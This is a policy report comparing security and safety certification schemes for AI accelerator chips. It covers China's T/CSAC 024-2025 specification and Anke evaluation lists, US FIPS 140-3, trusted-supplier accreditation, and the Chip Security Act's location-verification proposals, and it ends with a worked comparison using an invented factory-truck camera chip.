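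Twenty-three organisations drafted the text. Five belong to groups that design accelerators: Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's T-Head. Others, such as China Mobile and a regional power company, are possible buyers.

The specification has 19 requirements in seven areas. Eleven use the Chinese word for "shall" and count towards conformity. The other eight use the word for "should". These eight also have test methods, but a maker can decline the tests, and a chip that fails them still conforms.

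| Area | Mandatory | Recommended only |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Unique identifier | Identity certificate based on a root of trust; resistance to side-channel attacks; resistance to fault injection at start-up |
| Interfaces | A way to close debug ports; no interface that bypasses the protections; authentication for debug and serial ports | – |
| Firmware | No serious flaws that have been public for over six months; backup and recovery; checked updates; no return to older versions | Check of the firmware at start-up; protection of the start-up firmware while the chip runs |
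| Secure storage | Protected storage on the chip for keys | – |
| Cryptography | At least level 1 of the Chinese standard GM/T 0008-2012 | – |
| Fault detection | Alarm or log entry for faults such as power loss, broken links and damaged firmware | – |
| Data protection | – | Built-in root key; encryption of models and datasets; trusted execution environment |

### A chip that meets only the mandatory clauses

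An accelerator that meets only the 11 mandatory requirements must reject tampered updates. But an attacker with access to the server could write altered firmware directly into the chip's flash memory, and the chip does not have to check the firmware's signature when it starts.

Two mandatory clauses nearly close this gap by requiring the chip to report damaged firmware and to be able to restore its firmware from a backup. A checksum, which is a number calculated from the firmware, could be enough to meet the first clause. It would reveal accidental changes, but an attacker who alters the firmware can calculate a new one. The backup clause is harder to interpret because its test method suggests cutting the power during an update but also allows the tester to simulate tampering. A strict laboratory could alter the firmware and expect the chip to recover, while a lenient one could just cut the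 power.

The chip also gives a model's weights little protection. The mandatory secure storage is for keys and similar parameters, and the example in the text is memory that the maker can write only once. Model encryption is in a separate clause and is only recommended. A trusted execution environment, which would protect the weights during computation, is also optional.

The unique identifier is weak evidence of a chip's identity, because software could report a number copied from another chip. Attestation would need a certificate based on the root of trust, but this certificate is only recommended.

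One reason for a low threshold is that side-channel attacks and fault injection are a smaller risk in a locked data centre. Another is that few existing chips might conform to a much longer mandatory list. Making secure start-up optional is harder to justify, since even a microcontroller such as the STM32N6 can refuse to run unsigned firmware once the device maker has configured it.

### How the tests work

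For most mandatory clauses, the tester reads the maker's documents and then runs a simple test. The tester tries to install an altered firmware file and an older version, guess passwords for the debug port, and read or change the stored keys. For the unique identifier, a document or a demonstration by the maker is enough.

The tester scans the firmware for serious flaws listed in databases such as the international CVE list and its Chinese counterparts, the CNNVD and CNVD. Only flaws published more than six months before the test count, so a chip can pass and later fail with the same firmware. The six months give makers time to prepare a repair, but they also give attackers time to use the flaw. The scan finds only known flaws, so it misses any mistake in the maker's own code that nobody has reported.

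The cryptography test consists of checking that the maker has a certificate for GM/T 0008-2012 from the commercial cryptography testing centre of China's State Cryptography Administration. A foreign maker with a European certificate for the same functions would still need the Chinese one.

Most of the laboratory tests are in the recommended clauses. In the side-channel test, the tester measures the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions while the chip uses its root key, taking at least 100,000 samples. The maker must supply a signal that marks exactly when the calculation happens and say where on the chip it takes place. This makes the test harder to withstand than a real attack with the same number of samples, because an outside attacker would have to find the time and location without the maker's help.

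The number of samples matters because averaging *n* measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*. An attacker who collects 10 million samples can therefore detect a leak a tenth the size of one detectable with 100,000. The specification sets only a minimum, so a laboratory may take more samples but doesn't have to. Unlike a Common Criteria evaluation, the specification does not rate the effort an attacker would need, so two chips that pass may differ widely in how hard they are to attack. The clause covers only operations with the root key, not emissions from the compute cores.

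In the fault-injection test, the tester disturbs the voltage, clock frequency or temperature at least 10,000 times during start-up to see whether the chip ever skips its firmware check. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average, the chip would still pass a test of 10,000 attempts about 37% of the time. An attacker who can restart the chip every ten seconds would get through after about 28 hours on average. With 30,000 attempts, the chip would pass about 5% of the time. These figures assume that every attempt uses the best settings. The specification calls for the result "under optimal injection conditions" but does not state whether attempts made while searching for those settings count towards the 10,000.

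The secure start-up test is stricter than the clause it belongs to. The clause allows a chip that finds altered firmware to either stop or raise an alarm, but the expected test result is that the chip fails to start normally, so one that raised an alarm and started anyway would not pass.

For trusted execution environments, the method lists attacks through the operating system, through the software that manages virtual machines, and with physical probes. Intel and AMD, by contrast, consider physical attacks on memory out of scope for their own environments. However, the expected result is only that processes outside the environment cannot read or change its memory. A laboratory could interpret this as a purely software requirement and do little physical probing.

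None of the 19 tests checks the chip's arithmetic. The fault-detection test simulates a power loss, a broken link and damaged firmware, so an accelerator that produced wrong results without reporting an error could pass every test, including those for the recommended clauses.

A claim that a chip "conforms to T/CSAC 024-2025" can cover from 11 to 19 requirements, so a buyer who wants secure start-up or encrypted models has to ask for the results of the tests for those features.

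### The national committee's guide

On 12 January 2026, about six weeks after the association published its specification, the National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee (TC260) adopted a practice guide on the same subject. TC260 is responsible for China's national cybersecurity standards, but its practice guides are not binding. The guide covers the same seven areas as the specification, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide*. It also includes assessment methods and a table matching them to the requirements.

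The main difference is that the guide sorts the requirements into a basic and an enhanced level. This is more convenient for buyers, because a cloud company can write "enhanced level" into a contract, whereas under T/CSAC 024-2025 it would have to list the recommended clauses it wants. The two documents cover the same areas, but they come from different bodies, so the enhanced level may not match the association's eight recommended clauses. A company that has tested its chip against one document should compare the clauses before making claims under the other.

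The guide's title also refers to AI acceleration chips in general, without the association's limit to data centres. The guide could therefore be more useful to makers of factory or camera processors, but they would have to check whether tests designed for chips with fast links and large memories suit their products.

### How the "secure and reliable" evaluation works

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (中国信息安全测评中心) leads the Anke evaluation, which it runs with another state body, the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center. The lead center has a long history in security testing. In *信息系统安全测评业务白皮书* (2008), a white paper on its services, it described itself as the national authority for evaluating information security, responsible for analysing vulnerabilities and assessing risks.

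The evaluation covers processors for computers and servers, AI chips for training and inference, operating systems, databases, and the main controller chips in laser and inkjet printers. Version 3.0 of the evaluation guide added the AI chips and printer controllers, according to *AI晶片納入陸認證體系*, an article on the Taiwanese news site udn.

Companies apply voluntarily. According to udn's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列*, the centre accepts applications during two periods a year and in principle finishes within 90 working days, or at least 18 weeks. If the two periods are about six months apart, a maker that just misses one could wait most of a year for a result. A chip may therefore be on sale for some time before it appears on a list.

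Anke evaluators assess both the product and its developer on core technology, security, and continued development. They consider the product's whole life, including design, manufacture, supply and repair. Unlike Common Criteria laboratories, they also assess whether the company will still be able to make and maintain the product.

The result is valid for three years. *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026), an article by Tao Ran on the Chinese trade site IT168, describes this term as a change from one-off certification to continuing supervision. That reading is generous, because an expiry date forces a maker to apply again but does not mean that anyone checks the chip in the meantime, whereas national authorities do make such checks for a sample of European certificates.

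### The chips on the 2026 lists

On 26 May 2026 the two bodies published their second list of the year. Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* and MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), which is based on the official statement, both report that it was the first list with a category for AI chips. All nine AI chips on the list received level I.

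The third list was out by 21 September, when the processor maker Zhaoxin (兆芯, 2026) announced its result. The list included the first AI chip at level II.

| List | Maker | AI chips | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2, 26 May 2026 | Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 | I |
| | Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 | I |
| | Biren | Biren 166 | I |
| | Hygon | DCU-3G | I |
| | Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X | I |
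| | MetaX | MXC600 | I |
| | Moore Threads | PH100 | I |
| No. 3, by 21 September 2026 | Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 950 | II |
| | Kunlunxin (Baidu) | M100 | I |

Tao wrongly calls the third list the first to have a separate category for AI chips. He also reports that general-purpose processors reached level III, the highest, for the first time on this list. They were two Loongson chips and Huawei's Kunpeng 950. No AI chip on either list has reached that level.

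The May list drew attention because it omitted Enflame, Kunlunxin and Cambricon, which is often called "China's Nvidia" (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*). Their absence is not evidence that they failed an evaluation. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies can choose whether to submit their products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Kunlunxin's appearance a few months later is consistent with this. Cambricon and Enflame had also helped to draft T/CSAC 024-2025, but this evidently did not secure them a place on the May list.

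Xinchuang, China's programme to replace foreign hardware and software in sensitive computer systems, has its own procurement list, which is a separate approval. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei and Cambricon became the only makers of AI processors on it in December 2025. A buyer who hears that a chip is "on the state list" therefore needs to ask which list.

### What a level says about security

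A level combines several judgements about a chip and its maker, so a buyer who sees "level I" cannot tell whether the evaluators attacked the chip, which parts they examined, or whether the maker did better on security than on supply. An AVA_VAN number is narrower but easier to interpret, because it corresponds to a known attacker strength.

Anke level II has no connection with EAL 2, but the two are easy to confuse because the same centre, 中国信息安全测评中心, has also evaluated products by EAL. Its *分级文档编写指南 EAL4* (2017) is a guide for makers preparing their documents for EAL 4, with contents that follow the usual Common Criteria pattern.

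Comparing one company's products also suggests caution in interpreting the levels. Huawei's Kunpeng 950 server processor received level III, while its Kirin 9001X PC processor received level II. Tao thinks the difference may reflect how Huawei divided its effort among the applications rather than any technical weakness in the Kirin, but he offers no evidence for this. If he is right, the level depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the evaluation.

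Tao also writes that level II allows customers to use the Ascend 950 for sensitive work, such as managing financial risk and running language models for government. He adds that a level for one chip falls far short of a security assessment of a whole cluster, which also contains host processors, network equipment and management software.

### What a level says about domestic supply

The supply criteria are more specific. According to Tao's description of version 4.0 of the guide, the level III review covers whether the key steps of design, development and production take place in China. It also covers intellectual property, supply chain continuity, disclosure of known risks, and maintenance after sale.

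Two of these points do not always concern security, as x86 processors show. Hygon and Zhaoxin make server processors compatible with the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD use, and each has a product at level II on the third list. Tao sees a geopolitical risk in the licences behind such processors and doubts whether Hygon's processors could pass the stricter review for level III. A licence problem would not make a processor easier to attack, but it could stop the maker from developing the next one.

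The Kunlunxin M100 received only level I, although its supply chain is entirely Chinese according to udn's *對標輝達H20！百度崑崙芯首度展示全國產AI晶片M100*. This claim may be exaggerated, since it comes from press coverage of a trade fair at which Kunlunxin released no official data about the chip. If it is accurate, domestic production alone does not bring a high level, and the evaluators must have based the lower level on something else, possibly security, the maker's long-term prospects, or what Kunlunxin chose to submit.

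Evaluating each maker separately can also miss a dependency they all share. According to Tom's Hardware, the certified chip makers compete for limited production capacity at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which ran at more than 93% of capacity in 2025. A shortage at SMIC could delay them all, even if each company had a sound plan for continuing supply.

### What a place on the list is worth

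Commentators agree that the lists matter mainly for procurement. Tom's Hardware calls them a de facto catalogue for government agencies and large state-owned companies, and Li describes the certification as a passport into critical sectors. According to udn, the brokerage Guosheng Securities expects version 3.0 of the guide to be an authoritative reference for choosing AI chips. Analysts cited in 星島頭條's *内地首将「AI训练推理晶片」纳国测 9款齐入围 天数及壁仞股价曾升一成* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, think a place on the list will probably become a precondition for selling AI chips to government and large companies.

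Investors seemed to agree, as shares in Iluvatar CoreX rose by as much as 12% and shares in Biren by more than 9% on the day after the May list appeared. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI accelerators delivered in China in 2025, so a rule that favoured chips on the list would affect a large market that foreign makers still led.

Security is part of China's motive for replacing foreign chips, as its regulators showed when they questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. Switching to domestic chips removes the risk that a foreign maker or government could interfere with the chips or cut off supplies, but buyers are still exposed to ordinary firmware flaws in the replacements.

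### Whether the evaluation uses the technical specifications

There is no public sign that the Anke evaluators test accelerators against T/CSAC 024-2025 or the TC260 guide. T/CSAC 024-2025 does not mention the Anke evaluation, and neither of the two bodies that run the evaluation is among the specification's 23 drafters. Published descriptions of the evaluation refer to its own guides, whose headings are core technology, security and continued development, but not to either of the other documents.

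The dates also make a formal link unlikely for the first nine chips. The May list came out two days before T/CSAC 024-2025 took effect. If the evaluation took the full 90 working days, it began around mid-January, about when TC260 adopted its guide. The evaluators could have read the association's text, which had been public since November 2025, but the makers had designed their chips before either document existed.

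Both documents were available by the time of the third list, so the evaluators could have used them for the Ascend 950 and the M100. Even if they did, a buyer could not tell from a chip's level which of the 19 clauses it meets. For example, a state bank that wants to run its own model on an Ascend 950 can cite level II to justify the purchase, but it still has to ask Huawei for test results to find out whether the chip checks its firmware at start-up or encrypts the model.

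## The United States: cryptographic validation, trusted suppliers and chip location checks

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no certificate specifically for AI chips and no counterpart to China's list of evaluated accelerators. The US Cyber Trust Mark is for consumer devices, and NIST's draft on AI data centres is voluntary guidance. However, a federal programme validates the cryptographic part of a chip, and the Defense Department accredits companies that make chips for the military. Congress is considering a bill that would require exporters of AI chips to show that the chips have not ended up in China.

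### FIPS 140-3 and the cryptographic module

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and holds the keys. Federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use validated modules, so companies need a certificate to sell modules to them. NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the programme reviews the report before issuing a certificate. NIST scheduled certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, after which agencies should rely on them only for existing systems.

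The standard has four levels:

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that show tampering; users log in by role |
| 3 | Stronger physical protection, with keys erased if someone opens a cover; users log in individually |
| 4 | Tamper detection on all sides; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; login with more than one factor |

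A module receives a level in each applicable area of the standard, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A FIPS level is therefore a poor guide to how strong an attacker the chip can resist. The standard covers side-channel attacks, but NIST had not defined pass criteria for them when the programme began.

In an accelerator, the module would typically be the root of trust with its keys, encryption engines and random-number generator. The compute cores, high-bandwidth memory and links between chips would be outside it. A separate engine for encrypting memory may be outside it too. The security policy, a public document that NIST lists with each certificate, describes the exact boundary. NIST's list can also be used to check a maker's claim that a chip is "FIPS compliant", since a maker can use that phrase even if nothing has been validated.

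Unlike most of the schemes described so far, FIPS 140-3 tests whether a circuit calculates correctly. The laboratory gives the module inputs for which NIST has the right answers, and the module must repeat some of these checks on itself in use. The checks would probably catch a broken encryption engine, but they would miss a broken multiplier in the compute cores because the standard requires no such checks outside the module.

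### Accredited suppliers for military chips

The Defense Department worries that someone could copy or alter a chip's design during manufacture, for example by adding a hardware trojan. Since the 2000s its Defense Microelectronics Activity has accredited "trusted suppliers" for the steps of chip production, from design and mask-making to manufacture, packaging and testing. An accredited company must protect the design and keep track of who handles the chips. The accreditation covers the company's facilities and procedures, not any particular chip.

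The department's rules have required accredited suppliers mainly for chips custom-made for military use in important systems. They do not cover commercial GPUs, even when the military buys them. Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so the programme provides almost no assurance about them. Making them in the United States would not be enough by itself, because each later step, including packaging, would also need an accredited supplier.

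The programme also faces a technological obstacle. It began with IBM's chip factories, which GlobalFoundries took over in 2015. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and leading accelerators now use finer processes than that. A military buyer that wants the fastest AI chips therefore has to accept a commercial supply chain and check the finished chips for problems, which is much harder than controlling who handles the design.

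### NIST's guidance on hardware

NIST has also published guidance for chip and device makers. Its 2018 firmware guidelines, SP 800-193, recommend that devices protect their firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from them. A 2024 catalogue, IR 8517, describes 98 ways hardware weaknesses can lead to security failures. In February 2025 NIST released a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to chip factories and their equipment.

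The guidance is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. The draft profile covers keeping intruders out of a factory, so a company could follow all of it and still ship an accelerator with flawed boot code.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

US rules restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the government often loses track of a chip after it leaves the country. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to change this. The original text (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that covered chips have location verification mechanisms.

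The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who claims no legal expertise, quotes its main provisions. Exported chips would need a mechanism that enables "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a country of concern. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the listed options include periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so a chip might never have to report its location.

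The deadlines are longer too. Commerce would have one year to impose the basic requirement and two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030. Companies would also have to report to Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when someone has tried to tamper with it.

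Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An operator who knows the inspection date can prepare for it, for instance by borrowing chips to replace those it has resold.

The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a unanimous committee vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Either way, the bill had support from both parties. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed in early December to include the bill in the annual defence act, and that the bill had changed little. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become law,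 but it had not yet done so and the final text was not public.

### The case for location checks

Supporters point to smuggling that existing controls missed. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites press reports of a vendor arranging a shipment worth over $100 million in Shenzhen, and of more than 8,000 AI chips that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The House vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

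BIS could hire more inspectors, but a check run over the network could cover every connected chip repeatedly. It would also help inspectors decide where to look first.

Accounts differ on whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. But on 30 November it made a location tool compulsory for some of its customers, which casts doubt on the claim that tracking is infeasible.

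### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose because the signals don't reach into data centres and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual alternative, which relies on "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The reply cannot have travelled faster than light, so if the round trip took a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* has an upper limit:

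*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a chip is meant to be in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a server in nearby Singapore receives its reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 600 km from the server. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

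Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the limit to about 400 km. A cautious verifier would still use the higher speed, because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio.

Delays on the network or inside the chip can only make the chip seem further away. A smuggler therefore can't make a chip seem closer by slowing its reply, but an honest customer's chip can fail the check because of a delay. If congestion delays the reply from Johor to 20 milliseconds, the limit becomes 3,000 km. Hainan is within that distance, so this measurement cannot rule out that the chip is in China. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or use servers in several places, since the chip has to lie within every server's limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a dozen or more servers.

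The check is much harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to exclude Chinese territory. That leaves little time for the network delay and for the chip to compute its signature. The Georgetown think tank CSET puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to a press report relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of 20 miles corresponds to a timing error of 0.2 milliseconds.

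### How a smuggler could cheat

The method assumes that only the exported chip can produce its signature. If the chip were in China, relaying messages to it through Malaysia would not work, because the extra travel time would delay its replies. But if smugglers extracted the chip's key, they could leave a small computer in Malaysia to sign the replies while the chip itself ran elsewhere.

A location check is therefore only as strong as the chip's protection against physical attack. The attacker owns the chip and can work on it for months in a private laboratory. AMD and Intel treat physical attacks as out of scope for their protected environments, as their responses to TEE.fail showed, and a location function built on the same assumption would be weak against a determined smuggler. Extracting the key from each chip would still take time and money, which helps if the aim is to make smuggling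 more expensive.

Smugglers could also keep a chip off the network. The committee's text partly covers this by requiring a missing confirmation to be reported after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. BIS would then know that the chip had stopped sending confirmations, but not whether it was in China, in storage or broken.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent an accelerator in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would still pass every location check. The Commerce Department has separate rules for remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

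### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool, but has not announced a start date. An open-source program on the customer's server reads operating data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid. The tool also uses communication delays to assess the GPUs' location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

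The tool works with three generations of Nvidia GPUs but uses attestation only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the evidence depends more on software running on a server the customer controls. Hopper chips can sign attestations for confidential computing, so the chips themselves probably don't prevent the tool from using attestation.

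Customers can use the results in BIS audits, but Nvidia has not explained how it will establish location for them. In his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented the tool as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

### The security objection and the H20

Opponents argue that building a control function into a chip makes it less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location verification could compromise the systems that the chips power. The function has to accept outside messages, use a secret key and run on firmware, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in any of these. The collected data would also show where customers keep their most valuable hardware.

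The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, supports part of this objection. It encrypted phone calls but gave the authorities a way to obtain the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could block this access because the chip protected it with only a 16-bit checksum, which a random forgery would match about once in 65,536 tries. The flaw let users evade the control without exposing their calls, and smugglers would look for the same kind of mistake in a location check.

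Supporters answer that checking a chip's location is different from controlling the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder the chip, such as a kill switch, so a maker could still add one voluntarily.

To support location checks, a chip that can already sign an attestation needs to do little more than reply quickly to landmark servers, which estimate its distance from the response time. If the function can only sign replies, an attacker who misuses it gains little. The risk grows if the same channel can also change settings or install firmware.

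Foreign customers may not accept that distinction. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and US experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

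Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its security chief argued in a blog post that hardware kill switches would be a gift to hackers. He accepted software tools that customers choose to install, comparing them to services that find a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence became harder to defend by that standard in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped letting its overseas cloud customers choose whether to install it.

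The H20 dispute was difficult to settle because neither side could cite an independent examination of the whole chip. China has since put domestic accelerators through its own state evaluation, but that would not resolve doubts about a foreign chip. Proving that a chip has no hidden function is also harder than proving a stated function works, since a laboratory would need the circuit design and all the firmware, and could still miss a well-hidden change.

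### Who would test a location function

The provisions that Rehman quotes let Commerce choose the mechanisms but do not provide for a laboratory or certificate. Existing schemes could cover parts of the work. A FIPS laboratory could check that the chip signs correctly and stores its key properly. A reviewer at Scope 3 of OCP S.A.F.E. could try to extract the key and read the firmware to see whether the function does anything besides reply.

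Someone would still have to test the complete system by placing chips at known distances, measuring how often untampered chips fail the check, and giving others to a team that tries to make them appear somewhere else. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, could write the test method. A US government test might satisfy BIS but would do little to reassure the Chinese regulator or a European cloud company worried about American access. They would want a laboratory they chose to inspect the firmware, and Nvidia would have to decide whether to allow that. Customers can already inspect the program that Fleet Intelligence installs on the server, because it is open source, but they can't inspect the GPU firmware that signs the replies.

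## How the schemes differ: one chip put through all of them

This section compares the schemes using an invented example, a camera chip sold by a European company. The chip has a processor for the camera's software, an accelerator for neural networks, and a secure enclave that holds the keys and checks the first firmware to run. Another company builds the chip into driverless trucks that carry pallets around factories. The accelerator runs a model that detects people, and the truck stops when someone is in its way. The model is too large for the chip's memory, so the truck maker stores the weights in a separate flash memory chip.

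### Security evaluations of the chip

Under the EUCC, the chip maker would probably submit only the enclave. As a precedent, Common Criteria's international list, *Certified Products* (2024), includes a secure processor inside Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip, certified at EAL 5 augmented with AVA_VAN.5. The European Commission also recommends a protection profile for such secure subsystems. A certificate at that level would let the truck maker conclude that even a skilled attacker with the chip in a lab is unlikely to extract the enclave's keys.

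The accelerator could not easily get the same rating. The European Commission allows AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 only for products with an agreed evaluation method, such as smart cards and similar devices. For anything else, a national authority has to approve both the exception and the method.

SESIP and PSA Certified would examine the root of trust and the functions the chip maker chooses to claim. If the chip is set up as the manual requires, a PSA Certified Level 3 certificate would let the truck maker conclude that it starts only genuine firmware and withstands physical attackers of "enhanced-basic" potential. According to GlobalPlatform's *What is PSA Certified*, Level 1 can also cover a whole device, so the truck maker could get a certificate for the finished camera by filling in a questionnaire.

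A FIPS 140-3 certificate would cover the cryptographic module in the enclave. A US military depot might need that certificate before it could use the camera's encryption for sensitive data. The depot could conclude from the certificate that the encryption engine calculates correctly, but not that the accelerator does.

OCP S.A.F.E. is for data-centre devices, so it doesn't apply to the truck. But the chip maker could show customers the S.A.F.E. review of part of the enclave if it had licensed that part from a company like PUFsecurity. The Singapore label and the US Cyber Trust Mark are for consumer devices, so they don't apply to the truck either, though a doorbell with the same chip could carry them.

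### Safety and AI evaluations

ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't apply because they are for road vehicles, and the truck never leaves the factory. The truck falls under IEC 61508, which has an assessor examine the whole stopping function from the camera to the brakes, including random faults in the AI accelerator. A factory could conclude from the certificate how rarely the hardware should fail dangerously. The assessor would still have to judge the neural network with the help of TR 5469. If the chip maker had already calculated failure rates for carmakers, it could reuse much of that work.

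TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue would cover the model. The auditors would test it on fresh images from factories like the customer's, and a pass would mean that the tested version misses less than a stated share of people under the defined conditions. CertX's assessors could also check how much noise or poor light reduces accuracy.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show a factory that the truck maker manages its AI work methodically, but not how many people the truck fails to detect. NVIDIA's inspection lab would be relevant only if the truck also used NVIDIA's platform.

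### Laws and state evaluations

From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to the truck, and also to the chip because its maker sells it separately. If the maker designed the whole chip to resist the attacks in PSA Certified Level 3, the chip probably belongs in class II and needs a third-party assessment. An EUCC certificate for the enclave alone would probably not replace that assessment, because the act covers the entire chip. Buyers could conclude from the CE mark that the maker has assessed the security risks and has to fix vulnerabilities, but not that a laboratory has attacked the chip.

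Under the AI Act, person detection is a safety component, and it is high-risk if EU machinery law requires a third party to assess it. The truck maker would then have to declare the system's accuracy and show that it copes with faults.

In China, the association's specification T/CSAC 024-2025 covers only data-centre accelerators, so it excludes the chip. The TC260 guide might fit. An Anke level would help the chip maker sell to state-owned factories, but all the AI chips on the 2026 lists come from Chinese makers. US rules add little, because the trusted-supplier programme is for military chips and the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill, is aimed at advanced accelerators.

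### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Operator | Legal force | Object examined | Attacker or fault assumed | AI-specific tests | Validity | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUCC | EU; certification bodies issue certificates | Voluntary | Product, or a part the maker chooses | Attackers at AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None | Normally up to 5 years | Maintenance for minor changes, new evaluation for major ones |
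| SESIP and PSA Certified | GlobalPlatform | Voluntary | Chip platform or root of trust | From basic software attacks to highly skilled attackers | None | See certificate | Certificate covers only the listed versions |
| FIPS 140-3 | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Compulsory for US federal use | Cryptographic module | Tampering, depending on level | None | Usually 5 years | Changed module goes back to the programme |
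| OCP S.A.F.E. | Open Compute Project | Voluntary | Data-centre device and its firmware | Outside attacks; at Scope 3 also physical ones | None | One firmware version | New review, possibly of the changes only |
| ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO; testing companies certify | Voluntary but customary | Road-vehicle functions and their parts | Random faults, design errors, AI errors | Yes, under ISO/PAS 8800 | Set by certifier | Repeat the analysis |
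| IEC 61508 | IEC; testing companies certify | Voluntary | Safety function, including its chips | Random faults, design errors | None | Set by certifier | Reassess changes that affect safety |
| Trusted AI | TÜV AUSTRIA | Voluntary | Model and its development | Wrong answers, manipulated inputs | Yes, statistical | 3 years, with yearly audits | Result covers only the tested weights |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC; certifiers audit | Voluntary | Organisation | Poor handling of AI risks | None required | Usually 3 years | Product updates have no direct effect |
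| Cyber Resilience Act | EU | Compulsory from December 2027 | Connected products, including chips | Whatever the maker's risk assessment identifies | None | Support normally lasts at least 5 years | Maker must fix vulnerabilities |
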